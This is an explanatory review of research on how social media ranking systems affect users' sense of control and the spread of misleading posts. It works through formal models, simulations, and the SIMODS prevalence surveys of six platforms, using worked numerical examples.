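Time-estimation error, the gap between how long a session lasted and how long the user thinks it lasted, is an indirect measure of perceived control. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, used it alongside the Sense of Agency Scale in a small experiment on TikTok's autoplay and scrolling. With the standard design, their 20 participants overestimated session length by about four and a half minutes on average, although no session was planned to last more than 12. This result is hard to interpret because research usually finds that people underestimate elapsed time when they are deeply and enjoyably absorbed. The researchers suggest that rapid switching between unrelated videos may keep the mind busy and make a session seem longer. They treat the error as a rough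 approximation of experienced control. Tapal and colleagues report that direct questions about agency in a particular situation often fail to correlate with indirect measures, so researchers should not expect a questionnaire and a time estimate to agree.

The unwanted share is measured by asking users about posts in their own feed, much as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter. If a user rejects 25 of 100 posts in the ranked feed and 20 of 100 in the baseline feed, the ranking raised the share by five percentage points.

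Response to disinterest is a property of the software, so researchers can measure it with automated test accounts, as audits of TikTok's controls do. If football makes up 20% of a feed before the account presses "Not interested" and 5% afterwards, pressing the button appears to have cut football's share by three quarters. Researchers also need a comparison account that never presses the button, because football may become less common anyway when a tournament ends. The measure cannot show whether real people notice the button or use it on the posts they would reject on reflection.

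Researchers measure overrun, the time a user stays beyond what they intended, by asking how long the user intends to stay and comparing the answer with the log. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* instead included the statement "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should" in an early version of the scales that Burnell and colleagues later revised. The log gives a more exact figure, but the statement lets users discount extra time they had good reason to spend, such as when a friend sent an unexpected message.

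Willingness to pay for a usage limit is one measure of how much a user wants restraint. A user who gives up $5 for a 30-minute daily limit probably expects to exceed 30 minutes without it and prefers not to, since someone who trusted themselves to stop would have little reason to pay. Economists use related choices to estimate self-control problems. A refusal is harder to interpret because the user may have good self-control, underestimate future temptation, or want the option of a longer session on a sick day. Ability to pay also matters, since $5 is a larger sacrifice for some users than for others.

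A preference shift is a lasting change, caused by the system's choices, in what people want or choose. Clicks inside the feed are weak evidence of it, since users can only click on what the feed contains. A better test is to offer everyone the same menu of videos before and after they spend several weeks with randomly assigned feeds. Suppose users of an engagement-ranked feed pick two prank videos out of ten at first and four at the end, while users of a chronological feed go from two to three. The estimated shift is (4 − 2) − (3 − 2), or one video. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the change lasts. Researchers use formal models to explore how such shifts might arise, but neither a model nor a menu test can determine whether a shift is a harm.

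### One user, four results

Maria, an invented user, opens a video app planning to stay for 30 minutes and leaves after 50. She watches 100 videos. Four of the first 20 are makeup tutorials, and she presses "Not interested" on all four. None of the remaining 80 is a makeup tutorial. When she closes the app, she guesses that she spent 52 minutes there. The next day she goes through the 100 videos and says that she wants to see more videos similar to 70 of them.

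| Measure | Maria's result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Response to disinterest | Tutorials fall from 20% to 0% | The feed is under her control |
| Time-estimation error | 52 − 50 = 2 minutes | Her sense of time is intact |
| Unwanted share | 30 ÷ 100 = 30% | The feed partly conflicts with her wishes |
| Overrun | 50 − 30 = 20 minutes | She stayed two thirds longer than planned |

All four results can be correct. The 30 unwanted videos are the four tutorials and 26 clips of street fights, which Maria watched to the end without pressing anything. The feed responded to every click but also learned from her viewing time. Her accurate guess makes it less likely that she stayed because she lost track of time, although a guess at the end doesn't show what she believed after 30 minutes.

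Researchers who used only the first measure would report that Maria had full control of her feed, while those who used only the last would report that she could not keep to a plan. Neither measure would show whether she regretted the extra 20 minutes, so researchers would have to ask her and decide how much weight to give her answer.

### Objections to using stated wishes

Maria may have wanted to lose herself in the app. One of Monge Roffarello and De Luca's participants gave "to let myself be carried along" as the reason for opening TikTok, and the researchers accept that reduced agency can be a welcome form of rest. A low score for in-the-moment control therefore doesn't establish harm by itself.

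On the endorsement account, people who choose absorption and stand by the choice are acting autonomously, just as they are when they go to a film. Whether Maria's session was autonomous depends on what she wanted beforehand and what she thinks of it later. If she planned half an hour of distraction, the first 30 minutes fit her wishes, and the other 20 need a separate judgment. This standard does not assume that less use is better. *Autonomous regulation of social media use* (2025) identified four patterns of motivation among 521 users and suggested that more autonomous use can go with better experience and well-being, though not necessarily with less time online.

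A more serious difficulty is that stated wishes may be aspirational. Maria might say "30 minutes" because it sounds respectable, or reject the street fights because she would be embarrassed to ask for more. A platform that treated her statements as her true preferences might fill her feed with lectures she never watches, and a researcher who did the same might record her ordinary enjoyment as a loss of autonomy.

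Behaviour is also a biased measure of what users want. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, point out that choices also reflect temptation, habit and settling for the first acceptable option when tired. It is better to make stated wishes harder to fake than to replace them with behaviour. Researchers can collect answers privately, ask about specific videos instead of ideals, and repeat the question after the session. They can also attach a cost, since paying for a limit is stronger evidence than saying one wants it. Comparing randomly assigned groups helps too, as it does with other survey errors. Stated preferences would still be fallible, but if private answers, later regret and costly choices all agreed, politeness would be an unlikely explanation.

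The third objection applies mainly to preference shift. Friends, teachers and books change what people want, and people don't generally consider this a loss of autonomy in itself. A feed shifts someone's preferences whether it turns them into a chess player or a gambler. To call only one of these shifts a harm, researchers need a standard for which changes are illegitimate.

Bonicalzi and colleagues agree that influence alone does not defeat autonomy, even when a recommendation leads people to do what they would not otherwise have done. They see a threat when people act on motives they would not have endorsed with enough time or mental resources, or when the method of influence bypasses reflection, such as by exploiting a known weakness. Researchers could test the motives by telling the new chess player and the new gambler how their feeds had encouraged the interest, giving them time to think,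 and asking whether they still wanted it. They could test the method by checking, for example, whether the gambler's feed showed more betting clips late at night because tired users were less likely to resist them.

Each test has a known weakness. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose upbringing taught her that women should be subordinate to men and who, on reflection, approves of her role. She would pass a test of endorsement, although the same upbringing formed the values she used to judge that role. Requiring her to judge those values by further values only repeats the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later answered that reflection can stop when a person is satisfied with their motives and feels no restlessness or resistance. That ends the regress, but a thoroughly manipulated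 person may feel no resistance either. The test of method does not rely on the person's approval, but it requires a line between exploiting a weakness and ordinary persuasion, and philosophers have not agreed on where to draw it.

Researchers can identify strong cases without settling the dispute. A change in preference is a loss of autonomy under both the endorsement and manipulation accounts if random assignment shows that a ranking caused it, the ranking worked by exploiting a weakness, and users reject the new preference once they learn how it arose. The case of the gambler who learns how his preference arose and is happy to keep betting remains disputed.

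## Mathematical models and simulations

Researchers use mathematical models to work out how, and under what conditions, a ranking could reduce people's control over what they view or spread unreliable posts. Some models are purely theoretical. Others take their parameters from platform data or experiments, which lets researchers compare the predictions with real behaviour.

### A user with two selves

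*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping to stop. Like the host, the platform in the paper's model is trying to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to each item and, if the item appeals to it, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, and it can decide to leave whenever an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four numbers determine the outcome:

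- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- **p** is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A session has two parts. During the first, the reflective self is interested. The user sees one item for certain, a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each is worth v − W after subtracting the value of the user's time. In the second part, the reflective self has had enough, but the user keeps watching until an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. This adds p + p² + … = p/(1 − p) items, each of which gives the user nothing and costs W.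 The totals are:

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected welfare is negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. Otherwise, an increase in p makes the session longer and the user worse off. With v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Session length (items) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
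| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, engagement would triple and then fall to zero. It would peak at exactly the point where the user gets no benefit from the app.

The platform could also lengthen sessions by offering content that stays interesting for longer. With p = 0 and q = 0.8, the average session is again five items, but welfare is 10 instead of 1, so session length alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart.

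Moreish content can also be good for users if it is more valuable. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, so that v rises with moreishness. Welfare then rises from 4 at p = 0 to a maximum of 5 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.88. At the maximum, the user still watches an average of one item more than the reflective self wanted. So although overrun is a sign of moreishness, a platform that minimised it could leave its users worse off.

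Kleinberg and colleagues prove that engagement and welfare can also diverge without content becoming more moreish, if it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video that would have been enough. They prove that maximising engagement is nearly ideal for users if little of the content is moreish and all of it has similar value. They suggest that platforms ask users how satisfied they are to find out which situation applies. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

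The assumption that users correctly predict the average benefit of a visit makes the model fairly optimistic, because nobody in the model keeps returning to an app that makes them worse off overall. The model also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes what a person wants later.

### Temptation and the alternatives to a feed

While the two-self model is about how long people stay, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, consider which item they choose. Each item has an enrichment value, which is the benefit the user really wants, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. The user picks the option with the highest choice score:

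Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the user gives to enrichment when choosing. The options include something outside the platform, such as another app or sleep. The following invented values use λ = 0.5:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Comedy | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Stunt clips | 2 | 12 | 7 |
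| Outside option: another app | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Outside option: revising for an exam | 10 | 0 | 5 |

If the alternative is another app, a platform that maximizes clicks recommends the stunt clips, and the user gains 2. Recommending only the documentary is worse, because the user leaves for the other app and gains 1. The comedy is the best recommendation, because it is just tempting enough to keep the user, who gains 6. If the platform showed all three, the user would pick the stunt clips. If the alternative is exam revision, the platform should recommend nothing, because any of the three would draw the user away from something worth 10.

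Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform that knows these values exactly does best by recommending, at each step, the item that adds the most enrichment, given what the user will choose. Real platforms would have to estimate the values. Their method assumes that people weigh enrichment more heavily when rating an item than when choosing one, so differences between ratings and choices help to separate enrichment from temptation. It outperformed simpler methods on simulated users and on film ratings from MovieLens, a recommendation site run by the University of Minnesota. But ratings, like other stated preferences, can be aspirational.

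The researchers think their model suits YouTube and Netflix better than X or Facebook, where seeing a post is almost the same as consuming it. By that reasoning, it is also a poor fit for TikTok, where videos start playing before the user chooses them.

### Systems that change what users want

Both models treat people's tastes as fixed, but a system that plans ahead might gain more engagement by changing them. Suppose a user clicks on 30% of chess videos and 20% of prank videos, and each prank video the system shows raises the chance of a click on the next one by five percentage points. Over ten recommendations, the expected number of clicks is 3 for chess and 0.20 + 0.25 + … + 0.65 = 4.25 for pranks. A system that maximises the next click would start with chess, while one that maximises total clicks would show pranks, even if nobody had programmed it to change the user's tastes.

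In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues propose that designers estimate how a system would shift users' preferences before releasing it, and penalise unwanted shifts during training. In simulations, they trained systems with and without a penalty, then judged the recommendations by three sets of preferences: those the system had induced, those users had initially, and those users would have had under random recommendations. The systems trained with the penalty avoided manipulative strategies and still attracted engagement.

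A system's measured value depends on whether it is judged by the user's original tastes or their new ones. In the example, ten prank videos are worth 4.25 clicks by the new tastes but two by the original ones, compared with three for chess. Judging a system by its users' current satisfaction could therefore reward it for having changed their tastes.

Because people welcome some shifts in their preferences, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that designers need to know people's preferences about their own preferences, which resemble Frankfurt's second-order desires. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) points out that most research treats manipulation as incidental, although a company or individual could train a system to manipulate users on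 purpose.

In these simulations, researchers decide how users' tastes respond to recommendations. The results show that a system can have an incentive to shift users' tastes, but not that any deployed system does so. X's published formula adds up predicted reactions to individual posts, which creates less incentive to shift tastes, though ranking posts this way might still shift them.

People may also resist recommendations that shift their opinions, if they notice the shift. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less often once their opinions have moved too far from where they started. If a user begins by clicking on 80% of recommendations and halves that rate each time the drift exceeds a set limit, three such steps bring it down to 10%. The paper proves that if the recommendations and the opinions of the user's contacts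 are far enough from the user's original opinion, the clicking rate falls towards zero. The recommendations then stop influencing the user directly, but they may still influence the user through contacts.

Evidence of manipulation on real platforms is harder to obtain. Much of the earlier research used MovieLens, a non-commercial service whose operators have less incentive to manipulate users. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) instead studies Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using Barrier-to-Exit, a measure that estimates how much effort users must make to signal that their preferences have changed. A thriller reader who now prefers history faces a high barrier if they must rate many history books before their recommendations change.

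Rystrøm found that the barrier rose significantly over time, as one would expect if Amazon had made it harder for people to change their preferences. However, the analysis covered only users whose preferences had changed by this measure, so it left out anyone for whom the barrier was too high. Ratings also record what customers reviewed, not what Amazon recommended. Changes in the range of books or in reviewing habits could have produced the same trend, and the study had no comparison group of customers without recommendations. The result warrants further investigation, but it doesn't establish that Amazon's system manipulated anyone.

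### The incentive to spread unreliable articles

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024), in *A Model of Online Misinformation*, apply a similar analysis of incentives to information integrity. In their model, users see an article one after another and decide whether to share it. They enjoy approval but don't want others to call them out for spreading misinformation, so their decision depends on who is likely to see the article next.

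Suppose a user gains one point for approval and loses five for a public rebuke. With a like-minded audience, the user has a 60% chance of approval and a 5% chance of a rebuke, so sharing is worth 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 points. With a mixed audience, the chances are 40% and 15%, so sharing is worth 0.40 − 0.75 = −0.35 points, and the user doesn't share.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that grouping like-minded people together limits how widely an article circulates, but also makes people less reluctant to share doubtful articles. A platform that wants to maximise engagement therefore tends to create "filter bubbles" of like-minded users. Its incentive to amplify misinformation is strongest when articles are unreliable, users are polarised and the content is divisive.

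The platform in this model has no intent to deceive and spreads misinformation because doing so is profitable. The argument depends on users anticipating how others will react, so it applies less well to people who share on impulse. The model also represents the algorithm as an abstract policy and doesn't identify which part of a real ranking system causes the problem.

### Likes in place of replies

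Li and Gao looked for the cause in X's scoring formula. Under the 2023 weights, a rise of 27 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like can offset a drop of one point in the predicted chance of a reply. They argue that this helps low-credibility sources, because these sources attract more quick reactions (likes and reposts) and fewer thoughtful ones (replies and quotes). Among posts with the same total engagement, the share of replies among all replies, reposts and quotes was 33.0% for low-credibility posts and 46.4% for credible ones.

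To test the effect of the formula, Li and Gao used 40.3 million posts about the 2024 US election. They trained a neural network of the same type as X's 2023 ranker to predict four reactions: replies, reposts, likes and quotes. They then took 2,500 low-credibility and 2,500 credible posts, converted each post's score into a number of exposures, and simulated how users would respond. They ran the simulation 100 times for each scoring rule and kept everything else the same, which isolated one component as an audit of a live feed cannot.

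Changing the engagement weights was not a practical way to demote low-credibility posts. Of 2,083 combinations, 74.3% raised these posts relative to credible ones. The weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference. The few combinations that helped a lot would have drastically reordered posts, for example by counting only quotes.

Li and Gao therefore propose a gate that reduces a post's score if the network expects few replies and quotes:

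Gated score = S ÷ (1 + e^(−(R − θ)/s))

S is the usual additive score, R is the part of S that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s controls how sharply the gate opens. The table applies the main settings, θ = 1 and s = 0.5, to two invented posts that nobody is expected to quote.

| | Post C | Post D |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a reply, repost and like | 0.05, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.11, 0.05, 0.10 |
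| Points from replies | 0.675 | 1.485 |
| Points from reposts and likes | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Additive score | 1.675 | 1.585 |
| Share of the score that passes the gate | 34% | 73% |
| Gated score | 0.57 | 1.15 |

Post C ranks first under the additive formula, but post D scores well above it under the gate. In the simulation, which held total exposure constant, a threshold of 1 cut the low-credibility posts' share of exposure by 5.0%, and a threshold of 2 cut it by 8.1%. These are relative reductions, so a share of 22% would fall to about 21% or 20%, respectively.

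Low-credibility posts in this collection received, on average, about a third as many impressions as credible posts (a ratio of 0.334, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.223 to 0.508), although the paper's title asks why misinformation propagates faster. The advantage Li and Gao describe is relative to a hypothetical ranking that requires replies, under which low-credibility posts would have fallen even further behind. When they write that the gate narrows the credibility gap, they mean it increases the lead credible posts already have.

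The ratio also does not show that X's ranking reduced the exposure of low-credibility posts. Mainstream news outlets may have more followers, and a chronological feed might have given unreliable sources even less exposure. Without a chronological baseline, the study cannot measure amplification.

Another result casts doubt on the proposed mechanism. Setting the weights of likes and reposts to zero achieved only 6.9% of the gate's effect, though it should have solved most of the problem if they were standing in for missing replies. One likely reason is that replies already dominated the score. Likes and reposts supplied only about a seventh of the points, based on the average predictions for low-credibility posts. Much of the gate's effect may instead come from its steep penalty for posts below the threshold.

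The gate also does not single out false claims. Among 400 posts whose claims were rated by a language model, the gate demoted misleading posts slightly less than the others. Li and Gao found the same pattern in 851 posts with Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checks, and they say the gate is not a misinformation detector.

Replies may also be a poor sign of reflection. They take more effort than likes, but they can still be insults, and audits of live feeds provide evidence that they can express outrage. In Li and Gao's own data, angry or disgusted language made almost no difference to the balance between replies and reposts. A gate that rewards predicted replies might therefore promote posts that start arguments, making a feed more hostile while slightly reducing its links to unreliable sites.

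The simulated exposure ratio, 0.372, was close to the real one, which suggests the simulator reproduces the current distribution reasonably well. But X predicts how a particular person will react, while the rebuilt ranker used 18 facts about the author, the post and the time, and none about the viewer. It also left out negative reactions such as reports, and the researchers did not retrain it as users responded. Their estimates therefore cover only the immediate effect of a new formula.

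### A popularity ranking tested on people

Users' reactions change a ranking, which changes what later users see and react to. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a model of this loop and tested it on people in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. Each user sees ten news articles about the same event, clicks on one, and may then like or share it. A click adds one point to an article's popularity, and a like or share adds a bonus. The model can also personalise the ranking by giving less weight to clicks from people in other political groups.

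The model's parameters came from an experiment that showed randomly ordered articles to 432 people in the United States. Moving an article up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top article was roughly 2.2 times as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People preferred articles that matched their politics. About half of those with strongly left or right views liked or shared what they had clicked on, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists.

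An experiment with 1,534 participants then tested rankings that changed as people used them. One version counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other added 100 points for a like or share and gave left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants fully separate rankings. In the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. For right-leaning participants, the average rank of strongly right-wing articles moved up from 7.7 to 3.2. The simulation predicted the pattern well, with a correlation of 0.88 between simulated and observed results across the eight combinations of topic and ranking.

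This is good evidence that the loop can operate with real people, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding engagement, because personalisation changed at the same time. The simulations suggest that personalisation had the stronger effect. The experiment also had only three separate rankings for each topic and version. Later clicks in a ranking depend on earlier ones, so thousands of clicks provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

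The results concern only one part of information integrity. D'Ignazi and colleagues classified articles by the outlet's political stance and did not check their accuracy. They also measured what people clicked on but not whether it changed their opinions.

### What simulation can establish

A simulation's results can follow almost directly from its assumptions. In *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025) simulated a network of 200 users with several recommendation methods. They counted users as "infected" if they had recently engaged with fake content. On average, 47.6% of users were infected when the system recommended popular items, 40.5% when it recommended items at random, and 26.3% when it matched items to users' interests.

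However, the researchers had given fake items 1.5 times the initial engagement of real ones, and a popularity ranking promotes whatever gets the most engagement. They also chose the proportions of bots, influencers and misinformation based on their own impressions, because they found too little published research. The simulation is useful for comparing recommendation methods on the assumption that fake content is more engaging, but it provides no evidence for that assumption, and its percentages are not estimates for any real platform.

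Theory alone can settle some questions. Kleinberg and colleagues needed only one consistent counterexample to show that longer sessions do not always mean happier users. Finding out how often this happens on TikTok or YouTube requires measuring real users.

A simulation can support a claim about the size of an effect if its settings come from real data and its predictions hold up in a separate test. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. Li and Gao could compare their simulated exposure with real impressions only under X's existing formula, since no platform had used their gate. They suggest a field test on a cooperating platform to measure how real users respond to the gate.

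## Surveys of how much misleading content platforms show

SIMODS (Structural Indicators to Monitor Online Disinformation Scientifically), a European project led by Science Feedback, has tried twice to measure how many misleading posts people see on six platforms. Simulations can't measure this, though they can show how a ranking might spread such posts.

### Two rounds of measurement

Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* covers the first round of its survey, from March 17 to April 13, 2025. The second round covered October 2025. In both rounds, researchers found posts mostly by keyword search, and fact-checkers labelled a view-weighted sample of 500 posts for each platform in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain.

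The first two columns of figures show misleading posts as a share of posts labelled misleading, credible or unverifiable, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column also includes borderline and abusive posts.

| Platform | Misleading, spring 2025 | Misleading, October 2025 | Misleading, borderline or abusive, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 20.2% (17.7–22.6) | 25.0% (22.6–27.5) | 43.2% |
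| Facebook | 13.4% (11.5–15.4) | 14.9% (13.2–16.8) | 33.6% |
| YouTube | 8.5% (6.9–10.2) | 12.3% (10.6–13.9) | 27.0% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 10.6% (9.0–12.2) | 31.8% |
| Instagram | 8.0% (6.4–9.4) | 7.7% (6.5–9.2) | 16.2% |
| LinkedIn | 2.3% (1.3–3.2) | 1.0% (0.5–1.5) | 4.1% |

These averages combine countries with very different rates. In October, about 39% of the relevant posts on French TikTok were misleading, compared with about 17% in Spain and between 8% and 12% in Poland. Topics also varied by platform, with health accounting for about 80% of the misleading posts on Instagram but about half of those on TikTok and Facebook.

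### The rise on TikTok and YouTube

Only TikTok and YouTube showed a clear increase between the two rounds, and the researchers had changed how they collected posts on both. In spring, they used simulated searches and, for TikTok, a commercial data service. By October, both companies had given them access to research interfaces, and they combined the results with those from simulated searches.

Between spring and October, the TikTok collection grew from about 15,000 videos to 107,000, while its total views fell from more than 8 billion to 2.5 billion. Average views per video therefore fell from about 540,000 to 23,000. Weighting the sample by views limits the influence of the thousands of little-watched videos, but it cannot make up for popular videos missing from one of the collections. Misleading content may have increased on TikTok, but the new method could also have produced some or all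 of the measured rise.

Science Feedback argues that the similar results of the two rounds confirm that its method is sound. Repeating a survey helps rule out chance, but any bias in the method would affect both rounds. The match on X may also be partly a coincidence, since Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated a prevalence of only about 9% from the spring data.

Access to data also affects comparisons between platforms. The project requested a random sample of public posts from all six platforms, and only LinkedIn provided one. For the other five, the researchers searched for posts using terms chosen partly because they often lead to misinformation. LinkedIn may well have less misleading content, but some of its advantage could come from this difference in sampling. The Facebook and Instagram data also left out most small accounts, because Meta's research library covers only accounts above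 a certain size or with a verified badge.

### How much the search terms matter

About half of the search terms were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, and the rest were neutral. In a hypothetical example, 10% of the views found through neutral terms go to misleading posts, compared with 40% of those found through the other terms. If both groups of terms bring in the same number of views, the estimate is 25%. But if the ambiguous and misinformation-related terms represent only a tenth of what people watch on these topics, the true figure is 13%.

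*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of breast-cancer information in TikTok's search results, found that the amount of misinformation a search returned was strongly associated with how the query was framed.

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the spring data to estimate how much uncertainty comes from sampling, labelling errors and the choice of terms. For sampling, they used the Wilson interval:

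Interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share of misleading posts, n is the number of posts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If 200 of 1,000 posts are misleading, the interval runs from 17.6% to 22.6%. The formula also works when a sample contains no misleading posts, as with LinkedIn in Poland, where the interval was 0–1.1%. A simpler formula would have implied certainty that the true share was zero.

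To account for labelling errors, the researchers simulated corrections to the junior fact-checkers' labels 500 times, at the rates seen in posts that a senior colleague had also reviewed. This mainly shifted the estimates rather than widening the intervals. On French Facebook, for example, estimated prevalence rose from 16.0% to 21.3%.

To estimate the uncertainty from the choice of search terms, the researchers redrew the list of terms 500 times and, for each list, redrew the posts 500 times. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, in percent. The last column combines all three sources of uncertainty.

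| Posts | Sampling | Labelling errors | Search terms and sampling | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 17.9–22.6 | 19.7–21.9 | 12.6–25.5 | 14.8–26.9 |
| X | 7.3–10.4 | 8.3–10.1 | 5.9–14.0 | 6.6–13.6 |
| YouTube | 5.4–8.4 | 7.5–9.2 | 4.4–9.5 | 5.7–11.0 |
| French TikTok | 37.5–48.9 | 40.3–44.2 | 23.0–52.9 | 21.7–52.1 |
| Slovak posts, all platforms | 6.5–8.8 | 7.7–8.7 | 4.5–16.7 | 5.5–16.3 |

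The choice of search terms mattered more than sampling error in every row. Facebook's interval barely changed, but the terms may still have mattered there. The project had also searched Facebook by keyword, but Amarasinghe and colleagues had keyword data only for TikTok, YouTube and X.

The October intervals leave out this uncertainty, so TikTok's range of 22.6–27.5% is probably too narrow. This matters less for comparisons over time, because both rounds used the same approach to search terms and a poor list would tend to distort both in the same direction.

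### AI-generated posts

In October, the fact-checkers also recorded whether each misleading post contained AI-generated images or video. The share was 24% on TikTok, 19% on YouTube, 7% on Facebook, 4.4% on X, 2.6% on Instagram and zero on LinkedIn. TikTok's prevalence was 25%, which suggests that about 6% of the relevant posts there were both misleading and at least partly AI-generated. The true shares may be higher, because the fact-checkers did not try to identify AI-written text and could have missed convincing fakes. Science Feedback describes rapid growth, but it did not measure the AI-generated share in spring.

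Only 16.5% of these AI-generated posts were visibly labelled as AI-generated. Science Feedback gives labelling rates of 14% for TikTok, 1.8% for Facebook and 0.9% for YouTube, with no labels elsewhere. These are probably shares of the total for all platforms, because they add up to roughly 16.5%. If they were rates within each platform, the overall rate could not exceed 14%. The figures would fit, for example, 18 labelled posts out of 109, with 15 on TikTok, two on Facebook and one on YouTube. In that case, TikTok labelled more than 14% of its own AI-generated misleading posts.

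The position of the labels also matters. TikTok puts them on the video itself, YouTube puts them in the description, and Meta puts them in a menu that few users are likely to open.

Misleading accounts can also make money. The YouTube channel with the AI-generated "doctor" who promoted honey carried advertising. Among channels that appeared to meet YouTube's size requirements, 81% of low-credibility channels and 90% of high-credibility ones carried advertising. On Facebook, the researchers could confirm that 22% of eligible low-credibility accounts and 51% of high-credibility ones were in an advertising programme.

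### The argument that exposure is rare

A prevalence of 25% seems to contradict *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), a well-known review of mostly American research. The review argues that most people see little false or extreme content, and that a small group who seek it out see most of it. It attributes some of the alarm to large numbers quoted without a denominator. For instance, the 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in early 2023 had 776 million views in total, but this was only 0.04% of all content views on the platform there.

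Averages can also mislead when exposure is concentrated. During and just after the 2016 US election campaign, 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites. If 1,000 users had 10,000 such exposures in total, the average would be 10 per user, but 10 users would see 800 links each and the other 990 would see about two each.

SIMODS cannot show whether this pattern holds because it sampled views rather than people. TikTok's 25% could mean that every user sees a moderate amount of misleading content or that a minority sees a great deal.

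*Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) does not show how much misleading content each consumer saw, though it reports that a minority of users create most fake news and a majority consume it. The study used Twitter data starting in March 2020 and classified users by what they tweeted. It counted users as creators if at least 20% of their tweets were misleading, which applied to 8% of users, and counted the other 92% as consumers.

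### How far denominators explain the disagreement

The two sides' figures are shares of very different things. Every row in this table except the first comes from studies that Budak and colleagues cite.

| Result | Counted as misleading | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Posts that fact-checkers judged misleading, October 2025 | Relevant TikTok posts in four European countries, weighted by views |
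| 6.7% | Links to untrustworthy sources, 2016 | Political links that people saw on Twitter |
| 5.9% | Visits to 490 untrustworthy sites, around the 2016 election | Americans' visits to news sites |
| 0.1–4.4% | Visits to untrustworthy sites, 2017–2021 | Web traffic in the US, UK, France and Germany |
| 0.1% | Fake news sites | Americans' media diet, including television |

If posts on the SIMODS topics made up a tenth of all TikTok viewing and no other videos were misleading, TikTok's 25% would become 2.5% of all viewing, well within the range for web traffic. It would fall to 0.1% if these topics made up 0.4% of viewing. SIMODS did not measure the topics' share of viewing, so the conversion is only a guess.

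Li and Gao's collection of posts about the 2024 US election shows the same effect within one dataset. Links to low-credibility sources appeared in 0.82% of all posts and links to high-credibility sources in 1.38%, so low-credibility posts made up about 37% of the posts with a credibility label. Neither the 0.82% nor the 37% measures prevalence, because both count posts instead of views and the researchers could not label the other 98% of posts.

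Critics of Budak and colleagues focus on what counts as misleading. In *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think* (2024), published in the same issue of *Nature*, Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues defended efforts to fight misinformation as urgently needed. Later that year, in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024), Ecker, Tay and colleagues argued that the prevalence of misinformation is "nonnegligible if reasonably inclusive definitions are applied". Sander van der Linden, a co-author of both papers, said in Undark's *Is the Misinformation Crisis Overblown?* (2024) that the problem becomes much larger if it includes content that has some basis in truth but misleads, for example by leaving out context.

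The SIMODS data allow a rough test of this argument. Adding borderline posts, which support misleading narratives, raises the October figure from 25% to 40.5% on TikTok and from 15% to 29% on Facebook. The wider definition multiplies the estimates by 1.6 to 2, whereas a different denominator can easily change them tenfold or more.

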